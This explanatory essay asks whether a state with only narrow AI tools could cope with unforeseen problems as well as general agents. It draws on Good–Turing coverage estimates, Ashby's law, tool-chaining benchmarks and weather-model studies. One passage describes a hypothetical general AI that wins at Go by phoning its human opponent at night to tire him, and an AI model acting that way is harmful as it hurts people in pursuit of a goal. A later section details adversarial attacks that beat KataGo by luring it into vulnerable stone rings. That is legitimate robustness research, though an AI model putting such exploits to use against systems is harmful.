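# Can a set of narrow AI tools handle what nobody foresaw? General agents, specialist tools and building new tools on demand

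## What would a state with only narrow AI tools be missing?

Some AI systems do one thing, often better than any person, such as playing chess, planning a driving route or predicting the shape of a protein. Others, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test in a single conversation. Some researchers worry more about these general systems, and a few have proposed that governments hold back the most capable ones and get the benefits of AI from more limited tools.

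A common objection to relying on narrow AI tools is about competition between states. Suppose one state has a hundred specialised systems, each superhuman at its job, and a rival has a single AI that can attempt any task. The objection is that eventually a task will come up that none of the hundred systems can do, and the rival will win. This is plausible, but whether it is true depends on how often such tasks come up, how well general systems handle them, and how quickly the first state can get a new tool.

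### Tools, portfolios and agents

A *narrow tool* is an AI system that its makers built and tested for one kind of task, however well it does that task. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its folded shape, and does nothing else. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a textbook case. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains that Deep Blue's skill does not carry over to other problems because the program has neither the data nor the architecture for them.

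This limitation also makes narrow systems attractive, because people can foresee their scope and behaviour even when they cannot foresee their results. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) observes that a top chess program may make moves nobody can predict, but it will still only play chess.

A *fixed portfolio* is a set of narrow tools that nobody adds to while people are dealing with a problem. A hospital's radiology department has something like this on a night shift. It might have one program that flags bleeding on brain scans and another that reads mammograms. If a patient arrives with a condition that neither covers, the department cannot get a third program before morning.

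A *general agent* is a single AI system that can take on most kinds of task and choose its own steps towards a goal. OpenAI's Operator, released in early 2025, was an early and limited example. The user typed a request, and a language model clicked and typed in a web browser to book a restaurant or fill in a form.

Most general agents are built on a *foundation model*, a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. GPT-4, for example, was trained mainly to predict text, using about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by an estimate that Aguirre cites. The text contained the products of many different human tasks, so predicting it well required learning something about each task, and the model gained abilities its trainers had not planned. Developers then use *post-training*, further training that turns a foundation model into a system useful for particular tasks.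 They can post-train for a broad range of jobs or a single one, so a narrow tool may be built from a very general model.

*Commissioning* is the process of getting a new tool, from noticing the need to putting the tool into use. For a tool that recognises objects in pictures, somebody has to realise that the job exists and collect labelled pictures. Engineers then define a score that rises when a neural network gives a high probability to the correct label, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the score. The tool must then be tested, approved and delivered to the people who need it. The *commissioning delay* is the time between a problem first appearing and a new tool being in working use against it, including any time before anybody notices the problem.

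### Where the argument came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, published the blog post "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization" on 28 October 2008. Optimisation here means steering the world towards some outcomes and away from others. According to a later discussion page, *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources the system used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making it. Biological evolution scores poorly on this measure because it needed a planet and billions of years to produce its impressive results.

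The "cross-domain" half of the phrase matters more for a state with only narrow tools. Keenan (2008), in *How difficult is Artificial Intelligence?*, quoted Yudkowsky's example of a bee that builds hives and a beaver that builds dams. Neither can do the other's work, but a human who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Yudkowsky repeated the example in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a wiki entry last updated in 2017, and added that people drive cars and do algebra although our ancestors faced no similar problems.

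Keenan's post also contrasts an asteroid with a tiger. An asteroid on course for Earth doesn't react to what people do, and with enough warning a can of black paint will deflect it as well as a nuclear weapon would. A tiger does react. It chases a person who runs and waits under the tree if the person climbs. Within its own domain the tiger is far more capable than a person, but a piece of poisoned meat still kills it because it has no defense against poison. Unforeseen problems are worse when they come from a rival, who can study a state's tools and look for what they don't cover, than when they arise in nature and aren't aimed at anyone.

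The best-known early case for tools came from Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 GiveWell was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky criticised the institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and lets the user decide whether to follow it.

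Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions that both begin by calculating, from existing data, which action would maximise some parameter. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution step because they can usually separate the calculation from whatever follows it.

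So Karnofsky's line runs between advising and acting, and says nothing about breadth. The post speaks quite happily of a "tool-AGI", an artificial general intelligence that would answer questions on any subject and execute nothing. Breadth and independence are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other:

| | Shows its answer to a person | Carries out the action |
|---|---|---|
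| One kind of task | Google Maps proposing a route | IBM's Watson answering on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| Most kinds of task | Karnofsky's "tool-AGI" | A general agent |

People often confuse the two because both are called "tool AI". The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the term to July 2011, when Karnofsky discussed an earlier conversation with Jaan Tallinn. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind.

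Karnofsky did consider a related version of the competition objection. Some people had argued in conversation that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outpace other teams. Karnofsky replied that this would call for security measures against reckless developers, but would not support the institute's plan to design a safe agent. He may well be right, but his reply leaves open whether the reckless developer would win.

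### Three claims in one objection

The case for the general agent bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately.

A state with only narrow AI tools may lack a general agent's ability to handle *unforeseen problems*, meaning problems of a kind that no tool in its portfolio was designed, trained or tested to handle. GreaterWrong's wiki article *General intelligence* describes an artificial general intelligence as a system that could learn domains it had no knowledge of when it was switched on. How much this ability is worth depends on two things. The first is *coverage*, the share of problems that arise for which the portfolio already holds a suitable tool. If coverage is very high, the agent's advantage seldom matters. The second, which a definition of general intelligence cannot establish, is how well real general systems perform outside their *training range*, the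 conditions represented in the data or practice they learned from.

A state with only narrow tools might also lack *cross-domain insight*, the ability to solve a problem in one field with knowledge from another that its specialists do not normally use. The honeycomb dam is the standard example, but it leaves unclear whether one person has to know about both hives and dams. A hive expert and a dam expert might have come up with the same design by talking to each other. If so, a state could get much of the benefit by improving communication between its specialists.

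The remaining claim is that such a state would miss strategies that nobody asked a specialist to look for. The GreaterWrong article illustrates this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo plans only over legal Go moves, so it could never have tried to win by phoning Lee in the middle of the night to make him tired and play worse. A general AI with the goal of winning that game might learn that its opponent is human, that humans need sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. These facts come from different domains, and the plan fails if any of them is missing. For example, the article notes that understanding phones doesn't help a system that does not understand people.

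A state could own a superhuman tool for every step in that plan and still never make the call, because somebody has to think of it first. More tools would cover more tasks but do little to solve this problem. The state would need to give somebody the job of looking for unusual plans.

General systems are still not better at everything. GreaterWrong grants that human generality is patchy (we learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, though calculus is objectively the easier task) and that a specialist system mastered Go, despite some serious predictions that this would need general AI. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* questions whether building a general intelligence is among the best ways to reach a goal in a particular domain. It cites the record since 1956, in which narrow systems succeeded at chess, *Jeopardy!* and driving while general ones made no progress. The claim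 about general systems is now out of date because, as Aguirre notes, general-purpose models have since matched typical people across a wide variety of tasks, and human experts in some. But it is still doubtful that generality is the best route to any one skill, and that doubt is the reason to take a portfolio of specialists seriously.

### Who wants to keep AI to tools

Aguirre's essay is a detailed recent version of the proposal. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with one or two of these can be very useful and stay under control. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts.

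The essay proposes four measures. Governments would require developers to account for the computation they use. They would also set hard caps on computation for training and running models, which specialised chips could help enforce. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability for harm, with safe harbours for more limited designs. Regulation would be tiered, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the chips, though containing AI over the longer term would take international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

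Only "Tool AI" remains legal, and Aguirre's version of it combines narrow systems with general-purpose AI of roughly average human ability, under guaranteed control. The competition objection is weaker against this version because the state would still have some general AI to use. The objection is strongest against a stricter rule that allows only narrow tools, and a state that could manage under that rule could also manage under Aguirre's.

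According to Aguirre, developers can probably devise a way to score performance on nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and then train a narrow system to beat people at it. This is the most useful premise for defenders of narrow tools, but it covers only tasks that somebody has already defined, and an unforeseen problem usually first appears as a confusing set of symptoms. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has argued that some important jobs also come with too little data to train a specialist system.

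Aguirre argues that advanced general AI would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built it, so the state that won the race to build it would not end up in charge. A government might accept this argument about control and still want to know what it would be giving up if a rival built general AI and, by luck, kept control of it.

### A fair contest

A state without general AI still has millions of people, whom the story of the hundred tools and the one agent leaves out. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the general intelligence that builds the honeycomb dam is a person. The state can assign its engineers and biologists to an unfamiliar problem and give them every tool it owns. A general agent can use tools too. Aguirre describes current systems as composites, in which a central model can call on narrower models, search the web and run programs. So the proper comparison is between people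 with tools and a general agent with the same tools.

The rival also has people. Leaving aside loss of control, a state that adds an agent to its existing staff and tools should not become worse at solving problems, so the question is how much the agent adds.

A state with only narrow AI tools could be missing a lot. Aguirre lists advantages that no workforce can match: an AI does not tire, runs faster when its owner adds computing power, communicates at machine speed, and can be copied along with everything it has learned. But Aguirre also defines full artificial general intelligence as far more capable than any single human, with about the abilities a large collection of top experts would have if somebody could combine them. States already have many top experts and combine their work through meetings, journals and ministries. That process is slow, so much of a general agent's advantage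 may be speed.

The story also leaves out the state's ability to add tools. Treating the set of tools as fixed is a reasonable simplification for an emergency that lasts a night, but not for one that lasts a year, because the state can commission new ones. The commissioning delay then matters more than which tools the state had when the emergency began.

### An invented example: the power lines

In a made-up case, a state re-covers its rural power lines with a cheap, tough new insulation material. Two years later, the lines begin to short-circuit in damp weather because a microbe is eating the insulation. It leaves pits too small to see from the ground, which fill with water on wet days and let current leak through.

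The state has four superhuman tools relevant to the problem. Its grid-control system reroutes power around each failed line so smoothly that few customers complain, which makes the pattern harder to spot. Its weather system forecasts every damp night to the hour. Its materials system predicts that the insulation will last forty years under heat, sunlight and strain, but it was trained only on sterile samples. Its protein system could predict the shape of the enzyme that digests the insulation from its sequence, but nobody has swabbed a cable to get one. All four work as intended, but none was built to determine whether something alive is eating the grid's insulation.

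A line worker might notice slime on a cable and mention it to a cousin who studies soil bacteria, but that could happen in the first week or in the third year. A general agent with access to the fault logs might match the failures to humidity, notice that only the new material fails, find a paper on plastic-eating bacteria and request a swab, though a person would still have to climb the pole to take it.

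Once someone has asked the right question, the narrow tools become very valuable. Given a sequence from the swab, the protein system can predict the enzyme's shape, and chemists can use the materials system to look for a coating that resists the enzyme. A stopgap that needs no new material is to run extra current through the lines before a damp night, so that the warmth keeps the insulation dry. The grid-control system could do this the same evening, but it would never generate the plan itself, because its makers trained it to keep losses low and the plan deliberately wastes power.

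The state may also want a fifth tool to detect early damage in drone photographs. Training it might take an afternoon, but somebody first has to diagnose the microbe and photograph enough infected cable. Afterwards, the grid operator has to test the tool and distribute it to repair crews in every district. If all this takes six months and the damp season lasts four, the tool won't be ready until the next year's season.

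## How often would a fixed set of tools meet a problem it was not built for?

The power-line case is invented, and anyone can invent a case in which a portfolio fails. A state considering narrow tools needs to know how often such cases would come up. It can roughly estimate this from its own records, using a method that grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War.

### Estimating the unseen from a log

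Suppose a state has logged 500 problems over ten years and sorted them by type. Sixty of the types came up exactly once. The state has a tool for every type in the log. The chance that the next problem is of a type not in the log is about 60/500, or 12%, so the chance that the state has a tool for it is about 88%.

Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. Good (1953) published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. In general, if N1 types appear exactly once among N cases, the chance that the next case is of a new type is about N1/N.

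Exactly 60 of the 500 problems in the log were the only one of their type, and a problem would have been a surprise in last place only if it was one of these. If the next problem comes from the same source as the others, it should therefore have about a 12% chance of being a surprise. The state can make this estimate without knowing how many unseen types exist.

Good applied the method to four real collections, and the results vary enormously:

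| Sample | Cases | Types | Types seen once | Chance that the next case is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths in a light trap | 15,609 | 240 | 35 | 0.2% |
| Words in American newspapers | 43,989 | 6,001 | 2,976 | 7% |
| Nouns in an essay by Macaulay | 8,045 | 2,048 | 990 | 12% |
| Chess openings in a 1951 magazine | 385 | 174 | 126 | 33% |

A state would rarely face an unforeseen problem if its problems resembled the moths, but it would have no tool for a third of them if they resembled the chess openings.

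The estimate is fairly accurate when its assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 to 0.62 divided by the number of cases. With 500 cases, the typical error is 3.5 percentage points in the worst case, so the state's estimate of 12% means roughly 8% to 16%.

A bigger uncertainty is what to count as a type. Good treated two chess openings as the same only if the first six moves matched in order, and admitted that this was arbitrary. A looser rule would have produced fewer new openings. Similarly, a state could log "cyberattack" as one type or as five hundred. The sensible rule is to put two problems in the same type if the same tool would handle both. Coverage then depends on both the number of tools and the range of problems each can handle.

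### The long tail

Good's chess figures also show that returns diminish quickly. A player who learned the 48 openings that appeared at least twice would recognise about 55% of future games. Learning the other 126 would raise this only to 67%.

Many collections have this shape, with a few very common types and a long tail of rare ones. For an illustrative calculation, suppose there are a million types of problem and each type's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second commonest comes up half as often as the commonest and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The share of cases covered by tools for the commonest *k* types is

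(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The bottom sum is about 14.4. With 1,000 tools, the top sum is about 7.5, so coverage is 52%. Coverage rises to 68% with 10,000 tools and 84% with 100,000. The sums grow like logarithms, so each tenfold increase adds the same 16 percentage points. A state with 100,000 tools would need another 900,000 to cover the last 16% of cases.

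Google keeps receiving search queries it has never seen before. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), these made up 25% of queries in 2007 and 15% in 2013, and Google still gave the 15% figure in 2022, despite trillions of searches a year in between. But that figure overstates how often Google meets a new kind of problem, because a new query is often an old request in new words. Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search* describes how Google uses a language model called BERT to work out what people mean, and one such tool can handle a vast number of queries that nobody has typed before.

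Work tasks are closer to what a state would need tools for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found over 3,000 distinct work tasks in a sample of conversations with its chatbot. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the conversations, so ten narrow tools, one for each, would have missed about three quarters of them. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that use had since become less concentrated, partly because programmers had moved their work to another of the company's services. People chose to bring these tasks to a general system, so the tasks may be more varied than the problems that reach a ministry.

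### Speed can replace foresight

Coverage says how many problems find the state without a tool, but not how long they go on. A simple formula includes both:

uncovered problem-days per year = problems per year × uncovered share × commissioning delay in days

As an illustration, suppose the state faces 50 problems a year and its existing tools do not cover 12% of them. If each of those six problems waits 60 days for a new tool, the waits total 360 days a year, so about one problem is waiting on an average day. If the delay falls to 6 days, the total falls to 36 days, and on most days no problem is waiting.

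The same formula shows how speed compares with stockpiling. The table below uses the made-up long tail of a million types, again with 50 problems a year:

| Tools in stock | Uncovered share | Problem-days with a 60-day delay | Problem-days with a 6-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 1,440 | 144 |
| 10,000 | 32% | 960 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 16% | 480 | 48 |

A state with 10,000 tools could halve its problem-days by building 90,000 more, or by halving its commissioning delay. To match a tenfold cut in the delay, it would need about 630,000 tools. A state with only 1,000 tools and a 6-day delay has fewer problem-days than one with 100,000 tools and a 60-day delay. A state that can commission tools quickly doesn't have to be good at predicting what will go wrong.

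But counting problem-days gives every day equal weight, even though harm can slow down or speed up over time. Suppose a poisoning does half its harm in the first two days, half of the rest in the next two, and so on. By day 6 it has done seven eighths of its harm, so cutting the delay from 60 days to 6 prevents only about an eighth. An infestation that doubles every ten days is 64 times its original size by day 60 but only one and a half times by day 6, so speed matters far more than the formula suggests. Fast commissioning does little against problems that do their damage at once, so the state needs something in place beforehand, such as a tool, a reserve or trained staff.

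The formula also assumes that the state can work on all its uncovered problems at once. If six arrive in one week and only one team can build tools, the last problem waits much longer than the first. Both delays in the formula are also made up.

### Ashby's law and chains of tools

A result from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, seems to rule out small portfolios of tools. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby explained it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where the two meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to get the same good outcome every time.

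Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a response that works against one disturbance fails against all the others. With nine rows and three columns, the regulator can get the good outcome for three rows at most, using a different column each time. For a fourth row it has to reuse a column, which gives a different outcome. In general, a table with *r* rows and *c* columns leaves at least *r/c* different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. This is the law of requisite variety. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer who needs a camera with at least twenty settings to photograph twenty subjects that differ in exposure and distance.

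On this reading, a state that faces a million types of problem needs a million tools, but only if each tool works against just one type. Ashby also worked out that if each response can deal with *k* disturbances, the regulator needs only one *k*th as many responses. So 10,000 tools could be enough for a million types of problem if each tool handled a hundred of them.

In *The Law of Requisite Variety* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn reject the popular version of the law, that a controller needs as much variety as its environment. Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poison in a complicated world. They also allow for buffering, which absorbs a disturbance before anything has to respond to it. A grain reserve, for example, helps in a shortage even if nobody knows whether drought,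 blight or a blockade caused it.

Defenders of narrow tools can also reply that tools can be combined. If a chain may use the same tool more than once, 200 tools give 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million ordered chains of three. Most of these are useless, because a program that reads mammograms, for example, cannot use a weather forecast. But even if only one tool in ten can use each tool's output, 80,000 chains remain.

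This easily satisfies Ashby's law, but the law sets only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs and doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three guests and has whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar. Sherry would suit two of the guests and gin would suit the third, but none of them drinks whisky, so it adds variety without helping the butler. Most of the 8 million chains likewise add variety without solving any problem.

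Useful responses may also have to work together. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) illustrates this with thermostats in two rooms. The thermostats must be able to act independently if the rooms' heating needs vary independently, but their actions must be correlated if the needs are correlated. A state could have good, separate tools for its power grid, water supply and hospitals and still respond badly to a storm that hits all three, because nothing coordinates the tools.

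### Finding the right chain

In a state with only narrow tools, people would also have to work out which chain of tools to use, perhaps with help from a narrow tool that suggests chains. But the best measurements come from agents built on language models, so they are better evidence of how hard this job is than of how well a civil service would do it.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, tested 24 models on 750 tasks that required tools such as databases and web services. A task counted as solved only if the model succeeded in all three attempts. On average, models solved 39% of tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% of those that needed three or four, and 13% of those that needed five or more. In these tests, the researchers gave each model the tools it needed mixed with some distractors. When they hid the same tools in a catalogue of 1,168, accuracy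 fell by another 16 to 23 points. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews other work with the same pattern, including a test in which performance clearly fell as the number of available tools rose from 1 to 11,100.

DynamicMCPBench replays recorded results from the tools, so a model that finds a new route to the goal gets an error message and fails. When people checked the results of one model, they agreed with about 95% of the passes but disputed many of the failures. The absolute scores are therefore probably too low, but the drop with longer chains is large.

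Agents complete long chains of subtasks more often than their success on single subtasks would suggest. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models chains of up to twenty dependent subtasks in simulated software services. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 61% of twenty-subtask chains, or 74% excluding chains that no model ever passed. If errors were independent, an agent that got each step right 93% of the time would complete only 23% of twenty-step chains. The models' success rates on chains were 33 points higher than the product of the pass rates of each chain's subtasks. In 77% of the failed runs on chains that at least one model passed, the agent did all the work correctly but failed to deliver the answer properly.

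These agents had only seven tools, and every task began with a truthful error message that hinted at what was wrong. With so much of the search done for them, they handled long tasks well. The contrast with DynamicMCPBench suggests that choosing the tools is a large part of the difficulty, though the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

Sometimes no combination of existing tools fits the problem. Noticing this quickly matters, because the delay in commissioning a new tool runs from the day the problem appears. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice. The researchers ran three models on solvable tasks, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them, which left 1,036 tasks that were nearly all impossible. They then told nine models to judge whether each task was feasible and to stop if it was not.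 The best model, GPT-5.5, carried on in 23.5% of cases, and the worst in 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average from 54.6% to 17.5%, so how an organisation divides the job may matter as much as the quality of its models. A ministry could make the same mistake and spend weeks trying combinations of its existing tools before ordering a new one.

### When the log misleads

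The Good–Turing estimate assumes that cases are independent draws from a population that does not change. This assumption failed for the power lines because their insulation was new. Ten years of earlier faults could not have included a microbe that eats it, so a low N1/N would have been falsely reassuring. New technologies, laws and climates all make a log of past cases less reliable in this way.

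Even with an unchanging population, the estimate can be unreliable when the unseen share is very small. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) describes a proof that the ratio of the estimate to the true share may not converge to one, however much data there is. It does converge when the tail of the distribution roughly follows a power law. For a state, this matters most when coverage looks nearly perfect, because an estimate of one in ten thousand could be several times too low.

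The estimate also counts every problem equally. If, for example, an uncovered problem does ten times as much harm as a covered one, and 12% of problems are uncovered, those problems account for 58% of all the harm. A state would do better to choose tools by expected harm than by frequency, but it cannot work out the expected harm of a type of problem nobody has imagined.

The worst case for the estimate is a rival who knows the state's list of tools and aims at the gaps. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an attacker's knowledge of a forecast can make it wrong. In their example, a defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. So the attacker picks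 the third, and the two attacks ranked most likely never happen.

Keeping the list secret helps, but it isn't enough, because an attacker can learn things the defender doesn't know. In a second example from Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. If the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it wouldn't and switch to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while the weaker defense against both saves 576,000. For a portfolio of tools, this favours some broad, mediocre ones over a few superb ones.

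The US National Academies criticised the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk for treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had already shown that terrorists choose their targets and adapt their methods.

In the illustrative state with 50 problems a year, suppose a rival causes ten of them and aims every one at a gap. If 12% of the other 40 are still uncovered, the number of uncovered problems rises from 6 to about 15. With a 60-day delay, that is 888 problem-days instead of 360. A rival could also save up the gaps it finds and exploit them all in the same week, which would overwhelm the people who build new tools. It can also look for weaknesses inside a tool's domain, as researchers did when they found a way to beat superhuman Go programs.

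But the rival has to find the gaps, and the state still has people, reserves and ordinary software to deal with a problem that no tool covers. Commissioning new tools quickly also makes each gap less useful to the rival, who may have only a few days to exploit it before the state closes it.

### How much a general agent would add

A general agent has gaps as well. In Kamiński and colleagues' tests, the best model solved 51% of the tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. Newer models would probably do better, but an opponent can search for a general agent's weaknesses too.

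*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applies the Good–Turing estimate to language models. It argues that a model whose stated probabilities match reality must invent certain facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. These are arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch, which nobody can infer from other facts. The argument does not apply to skills, which carry over from one case to another, and an agent can often look up a fact it doesn't know.

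So the fair comparison is with an agent that solves some of the uncovered problems. Suppose it solves three of the illustrative state's six each year, on the day they appear. With a 60-day commissioning delay, the agent saves the state 180 problem-days a year. With a 6-day delay it saves 18, though the agent is still very valuable if those three problems do most of their harm in the first week.

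## How do superhuman narrow systems behave outside the conditions they were trained on?

In the coverage figures so far, a problem counts as covered if the state has a tool for its type. That assumes the tool works on every problem of that type, including those outside the range it was trained on. Some of the best tests of this assumption come from Go and weather forecasting, where narrow systems beat people or older methods on ordinary cases.

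### A bad player that beats KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers set out to beat it. It learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

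Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could give KataGo's neural network any position and see the response, but it couldn't inspect the network's internal numbers. It practised on early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The first successful attack got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and they ran the training again after the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

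The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, after training with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go so badly that human amateurs beat it. But Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

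These games all followed the normal rules. KataGo probably hadn't learned to handle rings because it had practised only against itself, and an opponent that plays like KataGo gives it little reason to learn about them. So a system's training can leave gaps well within its own subject, and its average performance doesn't reveal them.

### Patching the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using ring positions to start 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

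Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether stronger defences would hold. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had practised on many more ring positions. They also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. In each case they then trained new attackers against the finished defender:

| Defender | Search per move | Games won by a new attacker |
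|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |

The 91% came from a new trick. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture one of them, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other attacks in the table were all variations on the ring. Ring attacks also beat a professional-level Go program that the researchers built on a different type of neural network, the vision transformer.

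Each defence worked well against the attacks used in training but poorly against the next one. The different rings look much the same to a person and are equally easy to handle, and a teacher can easily explain the defence to a novice. The defended programs never learned the general idea, even after training on a great many examples. This is fairly good news for a state that keeps people working alongside its tools, because a player of modest skill who had heard about rings could warn KataGo's operator.

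The attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, so a rival who can choose where to attack needs relatively little computation. But when the program that had gone through nine rounds of training quadrupled its search from 256 to 1,024 visits, a successful attack took slightly more than four times as much computation. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical.

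### Forecasting a storm stronger than any in the data

Weather gives a fairer picture of problems that nobody designed, because no one sets the conditions to make a forecasting model fail. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studies FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and then repeats the step. The model is trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015.

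The researchers removed from the training data every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Low pressure at the centre means a strong storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For a control, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They made two more versions, one without strong storms from the North Atlantic and one without those from the Western Pacific. They trained five copies of the model on each of these four datasets and on the full data, and tested them on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

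One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions predicted that Lee would reach category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to about category 3. The forecasts for the other storms followed the same pattern. When the researchers started this version with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken, as if pulling it back towards the range in that data.

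The two versions trained without strong storms from a single basin did much better. Each forecast that every tested storm in that basin would intensify, and many of the forecasts reached category 5. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the full model. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another.

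But the model couldn't learn about hurricanes from every kind of storm. All the training sets included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, and these didn't help. Such storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. The model could apply what it had learned from storms driven by the same physical process, wherever they had occurred.

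In April 2024 the area around Dubai received 60 millimetres of rain in twelve hours, against a maximum of 33 in the AI models' training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that two of these models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast far too little rain.

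Similar storms had dropped as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, the researchers trained it further on altered data in which no similar storm outside Dubai exceeded 30 millimetres. It still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, which suggested that it had relied on those storms. However, the altered data also taught the model that such storms stop at 30 millimetres, which could have suppressed an ability to forecast heavier rain than its data contained. The FourCastNet experiment avoids this flaw because it removed the strong storms entirely, and its result supports the same conclusion.

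A state can therefore face a problem that is new to the country but covered by its tools' training data. A set of tools trained on records from around the world should cope with more surprises than the same number of tools trained only on national records.

### Record heat and an argument about averages

Real weather often breaks records, which provides a less artificial test than removing storms. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected every case in 2020 in which temperature or wind at some point on a global grid broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. It counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could set thousands. The paper compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a simulation run by the European weather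 centre ECMWF that calculates the weather from physics equations.

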